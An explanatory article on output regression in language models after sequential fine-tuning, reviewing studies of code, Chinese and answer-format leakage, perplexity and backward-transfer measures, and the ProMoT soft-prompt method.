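# Output regression after sequential fine-tuning: formats and domain content that appear in the wrong context

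## Training in stages and the meaning of output regression

Output regression occurs when a language model, after further training, produces a less appropriate kind of text for a prompt it used to handle properly. For example, in *TFGN*, Ganguli (2026) trained a model on English prose and then on Python code, and gave it the opening words "The history of artificial intelligence began in". Although nothing in the prompt called for code, the model continued with the kind of text it had last trained on: comment lines, a pointer to a licence file, import statements and a function definition.

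Developers run into this problem because they usually train a model more than once. Training a new model from scratch is expensive, so a developer who wants a model to handle a new programming language or answer in a new style usually trains an existing model further. Each stage of this training, on one domain or task, is called a phase.

### How training in stages works

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. During training the model processes real text, and an algorithm adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine its calculations) so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, write the quantity that this procedure reduces, the loss, as

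$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PT}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,x_N)\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{PT}}}\left[\log p_\theta(x_N \mid x)\right]$$

Here θ denotes the weights, x the preceding tokens, x_N the actual next token, D_PT the training text, and E an average. Pretraining is the first and usually largest round of this training, and it uses a broad collection of text.

Continued pretraining applies the same loss formula to different text. Code is one of its most successful applications, according to *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025). If the new phase contains only Python, the loss is averaged over Python alone. A weight change that improves predictions of Python then lowers the loss even if it worsens predictions of history essays.

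The same survey describes a "stability gap", in which performance falls markedly when training on a new domain begins and later recovers. Test results therefore depend on when the model is tested. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. The checkpoint from just before the latest phase serves as the reference model, and developers can compare later versions with it to measure what the phase changed.

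Supervised fine-tuning uses pairs of prompts and desired answers. Ji and colleagues give its loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{SFT}}}\left[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

with x now the whole prompt and y the whole answer. Every token of the answer counts towards this loss, whether it carries a fact or belongs to a stock opening phrase. A model that trains on thousands of one-word answers learns the answers and also learns to be brief.

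In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers. A scoring rule gives each answer a number, called the reward, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. For example, in *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained models on school mathematics problems with a reward of 1 if the model's answer matched the known one and 0 otherwise. This reward doesn't depend on the solution's format, provided the scoring program can extract an answer from it. If the successful solutions share a format, training makes that format more probable too.

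Any of these methods can adjust all the weights of a model or only a small addition to them. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is the common way of doing the latter. A layer of the network holds a large table of weights W, and LoRA leaves W alone and adds the product of two thin tables. Chen, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *SEFE*, write this as

$$W' = W + BA$$

where W has k rows and d columns, B has k rows and r columns, A has r rows and d columns, and r is much smaller than k or d. If W measures 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers; with r = 16, A and B together hold about 131,000. Subtracting BA restores the old model exactly. While the addition is in place, though, every prompt passes through it, including prompts about history. LoRA limits how many numbers change, which is no guarantee about which prompts the change affects.

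### Sampling and perplexity

To produce text, a program draws one token from the model's probabilities, appends it to the prompt and repeats. The sampling temperature T controls how adventurous the draw is. If the model gives token i the raw score z_i, its probability of selection is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At temperature T = 1, sampling uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the leading candidate. With two candidates at 0.8 and 0.2, the temperature of 0.7 that Ganguli used raises the first to about 0.88. Because sampling is random, the same prompt may yield prose in one sample and code in the next. A single sample therefore provides little information. The leakage rate is more informative. It is the share of sampled answers to out-of-domain prompts that contain the leaked format or content.

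The customary measure of a language model, perplexity, involves no sampling at all. It is the exponential of the average loss per token on a real text of N tokens:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

Suppose a text has four tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The perplexity is 4, as if the model had chosen among four equally likely tokens at each step. A lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better.

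Perplexity can detect damage to old domains, but Ganguli argues that it understates the damage because an average over tokens cannot show that the model has stopped writing prose. Perplexity probably also understates the damage because the test always gives the model real English text as context. In free generation, the model continues from its own tokens, so one stray import statement makes a second more likely.

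### What counts as leakage

Leakage is the appearance of material from one training domain in answers to prompts where it does not belong. In format leakage, the misplaced material is a form, such as an answer label, a code block, a characteristic length or a language. Chen and colleagues describe an example in models that take images as well as text. Such a model may learn to answer multiple-choice questions with the letter of an option, later train on tasks that ask where an object is in a picture, and then answer the multiple-choice questions with a bounding box, the coordinates of a rectangle. In domain leakage, the misplaced material is content, such as source code, licence text, or the vocabulary or topics of a subject. The two often occur together, as when a model answers a history prompt with Python code. It is a separate question whether the model could still have given the right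 answer in the right form. Chen and colleagues call the failure superficial forgetting if the knowledge may remain and essential forgetting if it is gone.

"Leakage" has other uses in machine learning. *Zero-Shot Cross-Domain Code Search without Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses "data leakage" for the possibility that a model saw the test questions during training. To guard against it, the researchers gathered 1,000 Rust samples from repositories created after the model's training data ended. Data leakage makes a model look better than it is, whereas output regression makes it visibly worse. Exposure of private data also differs from output regression, because a model that recites somebody's home address does harm even if the prompt asked for an address and the format was perfect. These problems can overlap, since licence boilerplate in the middle of a history essay may also be memorised text.

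An ordinary factual error does not change the kind of text a model produces. For example, a model might write, in good English prose, that artificial intelligence began in the 1850s. If it did not make this mistake before the latest training phase, it has forgotten something, but its output is still the kind of text that the prompt called for.

### Recent material and old material

In all the examples so far, recently learned material appears in older contexts, which is the best documented form of leakage. Older material can also reappear in newer contexts, but the evidence for this is more limited and needs more careful interpretation.

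Zhao and colleagues built models from scratch so that they knew exactly what the pretraining text contained. One of their small models was pretrained on several collections of solved mathematics problems, each with a recognisable style. Before reinforcement learning, it wrote 62% of its solutions in the style of one collection and 28% in the style of another, TinyGSM, whose solutions are short Python programs. Within the first pass over the reinforcement learning problems, nearly all its solutions followed TinyGSM. In most of the experiments, this kind of shift to one format coincided with better accuracy, so the return of an old format is a regression only when the format is wrong for the prompt.

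Ji and colleagues make the more general claim that models revert towards their pretraining behaviour when fine-tuned further, which they call elasticity. Their theorem treats a model as a device for compressing data and considers a large dataset (pretraining), a small one (alignment, the training that makes a model behave as its developers intend) and a still smaller third one that disturbs the fit. The fit to the small dataset worsens faster than the fit to the large one, by a factor that grows with the ratio of their sizes. If the pretraining data is a thousand times larger, the fit to the alignment data worsens on the order of a thousand times faster. However, the theorem assumes a single model of all three datasets together, so it leaves out the order in which training took place. The evidence for that part of the claim has to come from experiments, in which Ji and colleagues report that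 performance declines rapidly, then much more slowly once a model is back near its pretraining behaviour.

A prompt that resembles the old training data may not be enough to bring old material back. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) used an artificial language generated by layered rules, and fine-tuned a network on a version with half of the rules deleted. At each checkpoint, the network received the first halves of 8,192 sequences from the original language, in which each hidden node had an even chance of using a deleted rule, and wrote the second halves. Once fine-tuning had suppressed the deleted rules, nearly every node in the continuations used a surviving rule, even though many nodes in the openings used deleted ones. A toy grammar is very different from English, but the result fits the other two cases, in which the old behaviour returned through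 more training.

### From forgotten sums to favoured classes

Research on sequential training began with much smaller networks. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a network the 17 sums that add one to a single digit, such as 4 + 1 and 1 + 4, until it answered them all correctly. They then taught it the 17 sums that add two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within one to five trials on the new ones, to 1% after five more trials, and to zero by 15 trials. At first the network even got worse at 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets.

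A second experiment by McCloskey and Cohen comes closer to leakage. It copied a study of human memory in which people learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. People forgot the first list gradually, but the network lost it almost at once. When the correct answer was an adjective from the first list, the network's output tended to resemble the one from the second.

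French attributes such forgetting to networks storing everything in a single set of shared weights, which also lets them generalise to new cases. The loss was not always as complete as it looked, because other researchers found that networks often relearned the old material very quickly, though later work found cases where they did not. French's review left open whether the problem was inherent in networks of this type. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) concludes that forgetting is avoidable if the model has enough capacity and training keeps its predictions on the pretraining text from drifting. Most of the experiments behind that conclusion used models of at most 46 million weights, which is tiny by current standards.

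Image classifiers later showed the preference for recent answers most clearly. *iCaRL* (2016) describes a network that learned 100 classes of picture, ten at a time. After ordinary fine-tuning, it assigned every test picture to one of the last ten classes. When the researchers instead froze most of the network after the first ten classes, it favoured those first ten. The direction of a network's bias thus depends on which of its parts can still change.

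Masana, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Class-incremental learning*, call the preference for new classes task-recency bias. It can arise from the way a classifier turns its scores into probabilities. The classifier uses the formula given above for sampling, with T = 1, so the probabilities of all classes must add up to 1. While the network trains on the newest classes, the right answer is always a new class, so each step raises the scores of new classes and lowers those of old ones. The training data contains no pictures of old classes that would raise their scores again. Masana and colleagues found that forgetting fell significantly when the loss compared only the classes of the current task. *Incremental Learning with Repetition via Pseudo-Feature Projection* (2025) reports the same bias in newer experiments, where freezing the output weights of classes absent from the current data removed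 much of it.

In *Large Scale Incremental Learning*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested how much of a network had changed after training on 100 classes in five batches of 20. The network was strongly biased towards the newest 20 classes, even though its training included a small store of old pictures. They then froze every layer except the last, which turns the network's internal features into class scores, and retrained that layer on the full data. Accuracy over all 100 classes improved by 20%. The earlier layers had evidently kept much of the information needed to recognise old classes, but the last layer had used it poorly. Some loss remained after the retraining, so the damage was not confined to the last layer. Wu and colleagues also corrected the last layer's bias effectively with a simpler method, rescaling the scores of all the new classes with just two numbers, a multiplier and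 an offset.

### What open-ended text adds

An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, so even after training has badly skewed it, a program can mark its answer right or wrong. A language model chooses from its whole vocabulary at every step, so it can also produce the wrong kind of output, such as a program where there should be a paragraph, or a rectangle where there should be a letter. The remedy of Wu and colleagues, which scales down the outputs for new classes together, also has no obvious counterpart in language models. Python and English share many tokens ("import", "return" and "class" are ordinary English words), so there is no separate block of Python outputs to scale down.

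Output regression also makes answers harder to mark. When the correct answer is the letter B, a benchmark scores a wrong letter and a set of coordinates as the same failure. Some benchmarks add a second language model to judge whether an answer shows the right knowledge despite its form. Chen and colleagues point out that this does not help when the reply to a multiple-choice question is a bounding box, because the judge cannot tell from the coordinates whether the model still knows the answer.

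## Prose prompts that turn into code after continued pretraining

Continued pretraining uses raw text with no reference answers, so an observer has to read a model's output to see what has gone wrong. Ganguli did this with models trained on six kinds of text in sequence, and published samples of their output alongside full perplexity tables. In the samples, text that opens in English turns into Python, licence text or Chinese.

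### Six phases and five models

The phases were, in order, prose, Python, mathematics, biomedicine, Chinese, and JavaScript. The prose came from educational web pages, the code from a public collection of source files, the mathematics from OpenWebMath (a collection of web pages with mathematical content), the biomedical text from scientific abstracts, and the Chinese from general web pages. Each phase contained only its own kind of text.

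Five models were trained without any measure against forgetting. Four of them had the architecture of GPT-2 Medium, with about 355 million weights, and were trained on a billion tokens in each of the six phases. Two started from random weights and two from the published GPT-2 weights. In each pair, one model trained all its weights and the other used LoRA with a rank of 256. The two models in each pair had almost identical perplexities after the prose phase, so LoRA was probably used only from the Python phase onwards.

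The fifth model used the Llama 3.1 8B architecture but started from random weights. It went through only the first three training phases, of about 500 million tokens each.

### What the models wrote

After every phase, the models continued a fixed set of probe prompts. The sampler used a temperature of 0.7 and discarded the least likely tokens at each step, so the switches described below probably did not result from very unlikely token choices. The only prose prompt with published samples is "The history of artificial intelligence began in".

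Three samples date from just after the Python phase. The eight-billion-parameter model wrote the Python continuation described at the start of the previous section. Its comments contain English sentences about an apparently invented Chinese robotics agency, so the format changed first and the subject stayed close to the prompt. The output of the fully trained GPT-2 model that started from random weights changed more gradually. It began with "the early part of the development of neural networks", continued with a few sentences about training steps, then turned into documentation for a function's arguments, and finally into code that prints the number of steps and sets up a network's weights.

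The corresponding LoRA model first gave a good answer, "the mid-1950s" (the Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name, took place in 1956). It then produced a copyright notice, followed by a licence disclaimer that repeated until the sample ended. Ganguli calls this text Apache licence boilerplate, although much of its wording is closer to the MIT licence.

Two more samples were generated after the Chinese phase by GPT-2 models that had started from random weights. The fully trained model completed the sentence with "the 20th century, and it is still popular today", then produced a numbered Chinese heading and a passage about humanity, economics and society. The LoRA model wrote "the 1980s" and a comma, then switched mid-sentence to Chinese in the style of official documents, mentioning infrastructure, logistics and a law.

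Four of the five samples start with a plausible English phrase. A test of only the first few words would have passed them, and a test for only the correct date would have passed the LoRA model after the Python phase. None of the published samples returned to an English essay once the code or Chinese had begun, for reasons covered in the later discussion of mechanisms.

### Perplexity after each phase

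After each phase, Ganguli measured perplexity on unseen text from all six domains. These are the results for the GPT-2 Medium model that started from random weights and trained all of them:

| After training on | Prose | Python | Mathematics | Biomedicine | Chinese | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 33.79 | 18.44 | 53.62 | 31.12 | 33.01 | 34.89 |
| Python | 65.72 | 2.80 | 36.14 | 66.02 | 20.84 | 4.87 |
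| Mathematics | 38.02 | 3.57 | 14.76 | 29.02 | 17.49 | 4.86 |
| Biomedicine | 46.05 | 8.28 | 26.00 | 11.78 | 98.34 | 10.63 |
| Chinese | 89.83 | 8.27 | 44.59 | 41.57 | 4.68 | 8.54 |
| JavaScript | 67.44 | 4.30 | 30.95 | 43.29 | 7.26 | 2.48 |

The figures can be compared only within a column. For instance, GPT-2 splits Chinese characters into fragments, some of which are easy to predict, which is probably why a model just trained on English prose has about the same perplexity on Chinese as on English.

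Prose perplexity almost doubled during the Python phase. The average probability the model gave to the actual next token of an English text fell from about 3.0% (the geometric mean, 1/33.79) to about 1.5%. The mathematics phase then reversed most of this increase in perplexity, although it contained none of the original prose, probably because OpenWebMath consists largely of English sentences. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, checked 100,000 of its documents and found that 99.7% were in English, though three quarters contained LaTeX, the notation for typesetting formulas. Biomedical perplexity also rose and then fell, and after the mathematics phase it was lower than after the prose phase, even though the model had not yet trained on any biomedical text.

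The code columns show a similar recovery. Python perplexity rose from 2.80 to about 8.3 by the end of the biomedical phase, stayed there through the Chinese phase, and fell to 4.30 when the model trained on JavaScript. Training on Python had likewise cut JavaScript perplexity from 34.89 to 4.87. In this sequence, then, how well the model predicts an old domain depends heavily on how much the newest one resembles it.

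The prose column alone is enough to compare the four GPT-2 models:

| After training on | Random start, all weights | Random start, LoRA | Pretrained start, all weights | Pretrained start, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 33.79 | 33.77 | 17.88 | 17.88 |
| Python | 65.72 | 49.23 | 22.93 | 20.05 |
| Mathematics | 38.02 | 36.34 | 19.98 | 18.72 |
| Biomedicine | 46.05 | 41.78 | 23.69 | 20.55 |
| Chinese | 89.83 | 73.55 | 35.89 | 28.61 |
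| JavaScript | 67.44 | 59.17 | 28.84 | 22.90 |

Every column rises and falls at the same phases, but by different amounts. The Python phase raised prose perplexity by 94%, 46%, 28% and 12% respectively, and by the end of the Chinese phase it was 166%, 118%, 101% and 60% above its starting value. Pretraining and LoRA both reduced these increases, but LoRA also reduced learning. After the Python phase, Python perplexity was 3.76 (random start) and 2.86 (pretrained start) with LoRA, against 2.80 and 2.53 with full training.

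### Backward transfer and its blind spot

Researchers often condense a table like the first one into a single number, backward transfer, which compares performance on each earlier domain at the end of its own phase with performance at the end of the whole sequence. Ganguli adapts it to perplexity. Number the domains 1 to T in the order of training, and let M_{t,d} be the perplexity on domain d after phase t. Then

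$$\text{bwt}_d = -\frac{M_{T,d}-M_{d,d}}{M_{d,d}}, \qquad \text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{d=1}^{T-1}\text{bwt}_d$$

A score of zero means no forgetting, and −1 means perplexity has doubled. The average excludes the last domain because no other domain follows it. For the fully trained model with a random start, the prose term is −(67.44 − 33.79)/33.79, or about −1.00. The terms for Python, mathematics, biomedicine and Chinese are about −0.54, −1.10, −2.67 and −0.55. The five terms average −1.17.

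The formula uses only two rows for each domain, so the peak of 89.83 after the Chinese phase does not affect the score. If training had ended after that phase, backward transfer would have been −2.04. A further phase on JavaScript did not directly teach the model English prose, Python, mathematics or biomedicine, but it improved the score to −1.17, mainly because JavaScript resembles Python.

For the eight-billion-weight model, the score passes over the very moment at which the published sample shows code. Its prose perplexity was 33.23 after the prose phase, 50.41 after Python and 36.78 after mathematics. The prose term is therefore

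$$-\frac{36.78-33.23}{33.23} \approx -0.11$$

which looks like mild forgetting, although perplexity had risen by 52% in between. Python, which went from 7.90 to 12.97 during the mathematics phase, contributes −0.64, and the average is −0.37.

A second score in the same paper, the forgetting measure, uses the worst perplexity after a domain's own phase instead of the final perplexity. For the fully trained GPT-2 model with a random start, it is 1.77, compared with 1.17 for the size of the backward transfer. For the three phases of the larger model, the same formula gives about 0.58 instead of 0.37. This fixes the timing problem, but the score still measures how well the model predicts real text, not what the model wrote.

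Another difficulty is that dividing by M_{d,d} makes forgetting look milder in a model that learned the domain poorly. Of the two GPT-2 models with a random start, the LoRA model has the better backward transfer (−1.00 against −1.17), but it ended the sequence with higher perplexity in every domain except prose. In biomedicine, its perplexity rose from 17.61 to 49.49, while the fully trained model's rose from 11.78 to 43.29. The LoRA model's term is much milder (−1.81 against −2.67) because the increase is divided by a larger M_{d,d}. Comparisons of training methods by backward transfer should also report the final perplexities.

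### Does perplexity miss the change?

Ganguli writes that perplexity "averages over and misses entirely" the replacement of one kind of text by another. The paper's own tables contradict the word "entirely". Prose perplexity was 46%, 52% and 94% above its starting value at the three points where the samples show code or licence text, and 118% and 166% above it at the two points where they show Chinese. Anyone tracking prose perplexity would have known that something was badly wrong.

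The GPT-2 model's perplexity on prose was 65.72 after training on Python and 67.44 after training on JavaScript, but these figures do not show whether it would continue an English sentence with Python, JavaScript, Chinese or bad English. The low Python perplexity in the same row does not show this either, since a model that kept the two domains perfectly separate would also predict Python well.

The size of the rise in perplexity is also a poor guide to how a model will behave when it writes freely. Suppose a sound prose model moves 5% of its probability at every step to tokens that begin a piece of code, taking it proportionally from all other tokens. Every real English token then keeps 95% of its former probability, so perplexity on English text rises by a factor of 1/0.95, or about 5%, which might pass for noise. But the chance that the model writes 50 tokens in a row without starting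 any code is 0.95 to the power of 50, or about 8%, so more than nine in ten samples of that length would switch to code.

The models in these experiments had also deteriorated in other ways. For a shift towards code alone to double perplexity, almost half of the total probability would have to move to code. A model with such a large shift would rarely write several English sentences before switching to code, but the fully trained GPT-2 model did.

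After the mathematics phase, the same GPT-2 model's prose perplexity had recovered to 38.02, within 13% of its starting value. The paper includes no sample from that checkpoint, so readers cannot tell whether the model had gone back to writing essays or now continued the prompt with formulas.

Multiple-choice accuracy changed even less than perplexity. Ganguli also tested the models on 500 questions from HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model picks the most plausible of four endings to a description. The fully trained model with a random start scored 35.0% after the prose phase and 31.6% after the Chinese phase; guessing would score 25%. On 500 questions, chance alone can easily change a score by two points. The test compares the model's losses on four given English endings, so a model can answer a question correctly without being able to write an English ending itself.

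### How far the samples can be trusted

The paper shows five samples but gives no leakage rates, so it does not establish how often the failure occurs. It describes the prompt set as 18 prompts, three for each domain, in one place and as six prompts in another. It mentions eight baseline results but shows five. It also states a limit of 50 new tokens per answer, which the licence text clearly exceeds. Even with all 18 prompts, three prose prompts per checkpoint would be too few for a useful rate.

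The labels were assigned by hand, and the paper uses them to promote its author's own method, TFGN. TFGN adds a component to the network, and Ganguli reports that models with it kept writing English after both the Python and the Chinese phase. The paper does not disclose how TFGN works, and some of the English it labels "coherent" is barely intelligible.

Each result comes from a single training run, and the learning rates, which control how far each step moves the weights, are not public. The summary table also records a collapse for the two GPT-2 models that started from pretrained weights, but no samples from them appear. This is a serious gap because developers nearly always start from a pretrained model, and these two models lost much less on prose.

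The larger model's output is weak evidence about mature models because the network was barely trained. It shares only its architecture with the model Meta released, although the paper's introduction calls it a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, which could suggest otherwise. By the end of the Python phase, it had been trained on about a billion tokens in total, half of them Python. Ganguli estimates that even a billion tokens per phase would be roughly a hundredth of the suitable amount for a network of this size.

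### Results from other laboratories

Independent reports of a base model continuing ordinary prose with code or formulas after training on code or mathematics are hard to find. The most direct test of a comparable failure used Chinese, and it did not find the failure with English prompts. In *Examining Forgetting in Continual Pre-training of Aligned Large Language Models*, Li and Lee (2024) trained Llama-2-7b-chat, a released chat model with seven billion weights, on a billion tokens of Traditional Chinese, the same amount as in Ganguli's Chinese phase. They then prompted it with 2,000 English sentences and their Chinese translations, and used a program to identify the language of each answer.

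Before the extra training, all the answers to English prompts were in English. Afterwards 99.55% still were, and four of the 2,000 answers (0.20%) were in Chinese. The language-detection program assigns one language to a whole answer, so it could miss a brief switch, but it would probably have caught answers like the two that Ganguli published. The training did change how the model answered Chinese prompts. The share answered in Chinese rose from 0.95% to 83.5%, and those answers became far more repetitive. The increase was largely a return to earlier behaviour, because the base model had answered 79.45% of the Chinese prompts in Chinese before chat training made it reply in English.

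Ganguli names Li and Lee's paper as the closest earlier work but cites only its conclusion that simple methods do not prevent forgetting, not its finding on English prompts. The two sets of results need not conflict. Li and Lee's model was about twenty times the size of GPT-2 Medium, had been pretrained extensively and had also learned to hold conversations. The learning rate may also matter. When Li and Lee used LoRA, a tenfold increase in the learning rate raised the share of Chinese answers to Chinese prompts from 29% to 91%, although answers to English prompts stayed 99.5% English. The simplest explanation is that a billion tokens of new text can displace prose in a small or barely trained model but need not do so in a well-trained one. Samples from Ganguli's pretrained GPT-2 models would have helped test this.

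Biderman and colleagues trained the released Llama-2-7B on up to 20 billion tokens of Python, twenty times as many as in Ganguli's Python phase and from the same collection. They measured forgetting as average accuracy on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science, where guessing would score about 33%. After 20 billion tokens, the average was 54.5% with full training and 61.7% with LoRA at rank 256. Training on OpenWebMath caused less forgetting, with an average of about 61% under either method, which fits the recovery of prose during Ganguli's mathematics phase. LoRA again learned less, as the best LoRA model solved 22.4% of a set of programming problems at the first attempt, against 26.3% with full training. The multiple-choice tests compare the probabilities of given answers, as HellaSwag does in Ganguli's paper, so they cannot show whether the model would have written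 code after an English opening.

Two mathematics projects contain hints of a different problem with the form of answers. In *LLEMMA*, Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) tested Code Llama, which is Llama 2 trained on another 500 billion tokens of code, on 32 mathematics questions from the SAT, a US college admission test. The seven-billion-weight version answered three correctly (9.4%), while Llama 2 answered eight, the average expected from guessing. Azerbayev and colleagues attribute the low score largely to reasoning that did not end in a valid answer. The 34-billion-weight version answered 13 correctly (40.6%), so not all code-trained models had this problem. With so few questions, the comparison with Llama 2 is only suggestive.

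The second hint comes from *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which trained a general model with 1.3 billion weights separately on several mathematical collections. After training on 150 billion tokens of MathPile, which consists mostly of scientific papers, the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from the Chinese university entrance examination fell from 17.9% to 2.8%. A score so far below guessing suggests that most answers did not name a valid option. Shao and colleagues conclude more broadly that collections dominated by English can hinder mathematical reasoning in Chinese.

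Shao and colleagues' main model began as a code model with seven billion weights and was trained on another 500 billion tokens, mainly of mathematics. They report that the mathematics training improved its results on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, two broad benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, so such training does not always damage other abilities. However, 10% of the training text was ordinary English and Chinese and 20% was general code, whereas Ganguli's phases contained no older material.

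*FastDraft* (2024) directly compares continued pretraining on code alone with training on the same amount of code mixed with prose, though only in a small draft model, which proposes tokens for a larger model to accept or reject. On natural-language tasks, the larger model accepted clearly fewer tokens from the draft model trained on code alone. The acceptance rate reflects misplaced code more directly than a multiple-choice test does, because the larger model rejects tokens that do not suit the preceding text, but it also reflects every other kind of poor guess.

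## Formats and subject matter carried over from supervised fine-tuning

The answers in a supervised fine-tuning dataset usually share a form. Sentiment datasets have one-word labels, translation datasets have sentences in a single target language, and many datasets of questions about pictures have answers of a word or two. A model can learn this form along with the task and then use it for every prompt. Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) named this format specialization in *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, and their definition of format includes punctuation and capitalisation.

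### "True" as the answer to a trivia question

Wang and colleagues worked mainly with mT5 XXL, a 13-billion-parameter model pretrained on text in many languages. They fine-tuned it on RTE (Recognizing Textual Entailment), a dataset with 2,490 training examples. Each example has two passages, and the model answers "True" if the second follows from the first and "False" if not.

During training, they also tested the model on trivia questions, each preceded by one solved example that showed the answer format. After 300 training steps (64 examples each, or fewer than eight passes over a small dataset), 90% of its replies to these questions were "True" or "False". After 500 steps, it also gave one of these two answers to more than 99% of requests for a German translation. Its summaries got worse too. For a news story about Lewis Hamilton winning the Italian Grand Prix, the fine-tuned model wrote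 "True", while the pretrained model mistakenly wrote that Hamilton had won the British Grand Prix.

A second fine-tuning task, OpenbookQA, helps separate format from subject. It contains science questions with four options, which the model answers with a letter from A to D. The table compares the two fine-tuned models on six of Wang and colleagues' eight test tasks, again with one solved example in each prompt. The first four rows give the percentage of correct answers, and the last two give scores for overlap with a reference text.

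| Test task | Expected answer | Pretrained | Tuned on "True"/"False" | Tuned on letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB (does a statement follow from a text?) | "True", "False" or "Neither" | 46.43 | 73.21 | 0.00 |
| WiC (does a word have the same sense twice?) | "True" or "False" | 49.69 | 50.00 | 0.00 |
| TriviaQA | A short phrase | 17.58 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Web Questions | A short phrase | 9.70 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
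| English to German | A German sentence | 3.97 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| XSum | A one-sentence summary | 6.41 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The model tuned on "True" and "False" kept its scores only on the two tasks that use those words, and the model tuned on letters lost its scores on those two as well. If a model had forgotten how to compare two passages, it would still be as accurate as guessing on a task with two or three possible answers. A score of zero is far worse than that, so the model must have stopped giving valid answers.

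The average over all eight tasks hides most of this damage. For the model tuned on "True" and "False", it fell only from 17.5 to 15.4, because the gain on CB offset much of the loss on the six tasks that had collapsed.

Fine-tuning on English-to-French translation left traces that are easier to recognize. When asked to translate an English sentence into German, the model wrote a fluent French translation. When asked where Harley-Davidson has its headquarters, it repeated the question, answered "Milwaukee, Wisconsin", and then kept repeating questions and answers. The reply contains the right answer but would fail an exact-match test.

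The pattern was less uniform in PaLM 8B, which has the decoder-only design of most current language models. French fine-tuning cut its score for translation into German from 23.85 to 3.77, while its trivia score fell only from 44.69 to 37.09. Leakage in this model may have been heaviest for prompts that resembled the training prompts. This is a guess without sample outputs, because bad German would also lower the score.

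### Form before content

A simple calculation suggests why a model learns the form of an answer so early. Suppose that before fine-tuning it gives the correct label a probability of one in a thousand, because it gives most of the probability to longer answers. The loss on that label is ln 1,000, or about 6.9. If the model learns only to answer "True" or "False" with equal probability, the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.7. Learning the format therefore removes about nine tenths of the loss before the model has learned anything about whether one passage follows from another.

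Wang and colleagues tested the order of learning by shuffling the labels in RTE. The answers in the shuffled dataset are still "True" and "False" but have no connection with the passages, so the format is the main thing it can teach. They then compared two gradients for the same passages. A gradient records how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. If g is the gradient with the real labels and g_format the gradient with the shuffled ones, their similarity is

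$$\cos(g, g_{\text{format}}) = \frac{g\cdot g_{\text{format}}}{\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{format}}\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity between the two gradients is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It was close to 1 at the start of fine-tuning, so the real labels were changing the model in almost the same way as meaningless ones. After 400 steps on the real dataset, it had dropped to about 0.2. Most of the drop came after step 300, around the time when the share of "True" and "False" answers to trivia questions levelled off.

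The high similarity at the start is more informative than the lower value later. Once the model knows the format, a wrong label pushes it in the opposite direction from the right one, so the similarity has to fall. Some of the similarity arises only because shuffling two roughly equally common labels leaves about half of them correct. The test supports the claim that the model learns format first, but it cannot show that the model stores format and content in different weights.

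*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) likewise describes format specialization as a rapid, early form of forgetting that may leave deeper knowledge intact. Wang and colleagues' next step provides the strongest evidence for that possibility.

### A removable prompt that absorbs the format

If the trouble comes from writing the format into the model's weights, it should disappear when the format can be stored elsewhere. Wang and colleagues used a soft prompt for this, a series of trainable vectors placed before the input. These vectors are the same size as the vectors for ordinary tokens, but they need not correspond to any word. Most of the experiments used 100 of them.

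The method, which its inventors call ProMoT, has two stages. The first trains the soft prompt P for up to 5,000 steps while the model's original weights θ₀ stay fixed. The second fixes the trained prompt P* and fine-tunes the model's weights for up to 1,000 steps with the prompt in place:

$$P^* = \arg\min_P\, -\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_{\theta_0}(y \mid P, x)\right]$$

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta\, -\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_{\theta}(y \mid P^*, x)\right]$$

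At the start of the second stage, the soft prompt already makes the model answer "True" or "False", so learning this format in the weights would reduce the loss only a little. For tasks that need a different format, the user removes the soft prompt and keeps the fine-tuned weights.

Wang and colleagues also tried several variations that lack one ingredient of the method. All the rows below use mT5 XXL and RTE.

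| Training | RTE | TriviaQA | English to German | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.65 | 17.58 | 3.97 | 6.41 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 92.06 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Soft prompt first, then model | 92.78 | 17.64 | 2.02 | 7.02 |
| Soft prompt and model together | 90.97 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Fixed random soft prompt | 92.06 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| One solved example in each training prompt | 90.97 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

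With the two-stage method, the model learned RTE as well as before and could still answer trivia questions and write summaries. A random prompt and a jointly trained prompt both failed, so adding extra vectors was not enough. The prompt had to produce the format before the main weights began to change. This makes the experiment a fairly convincing causal test of format specialization.

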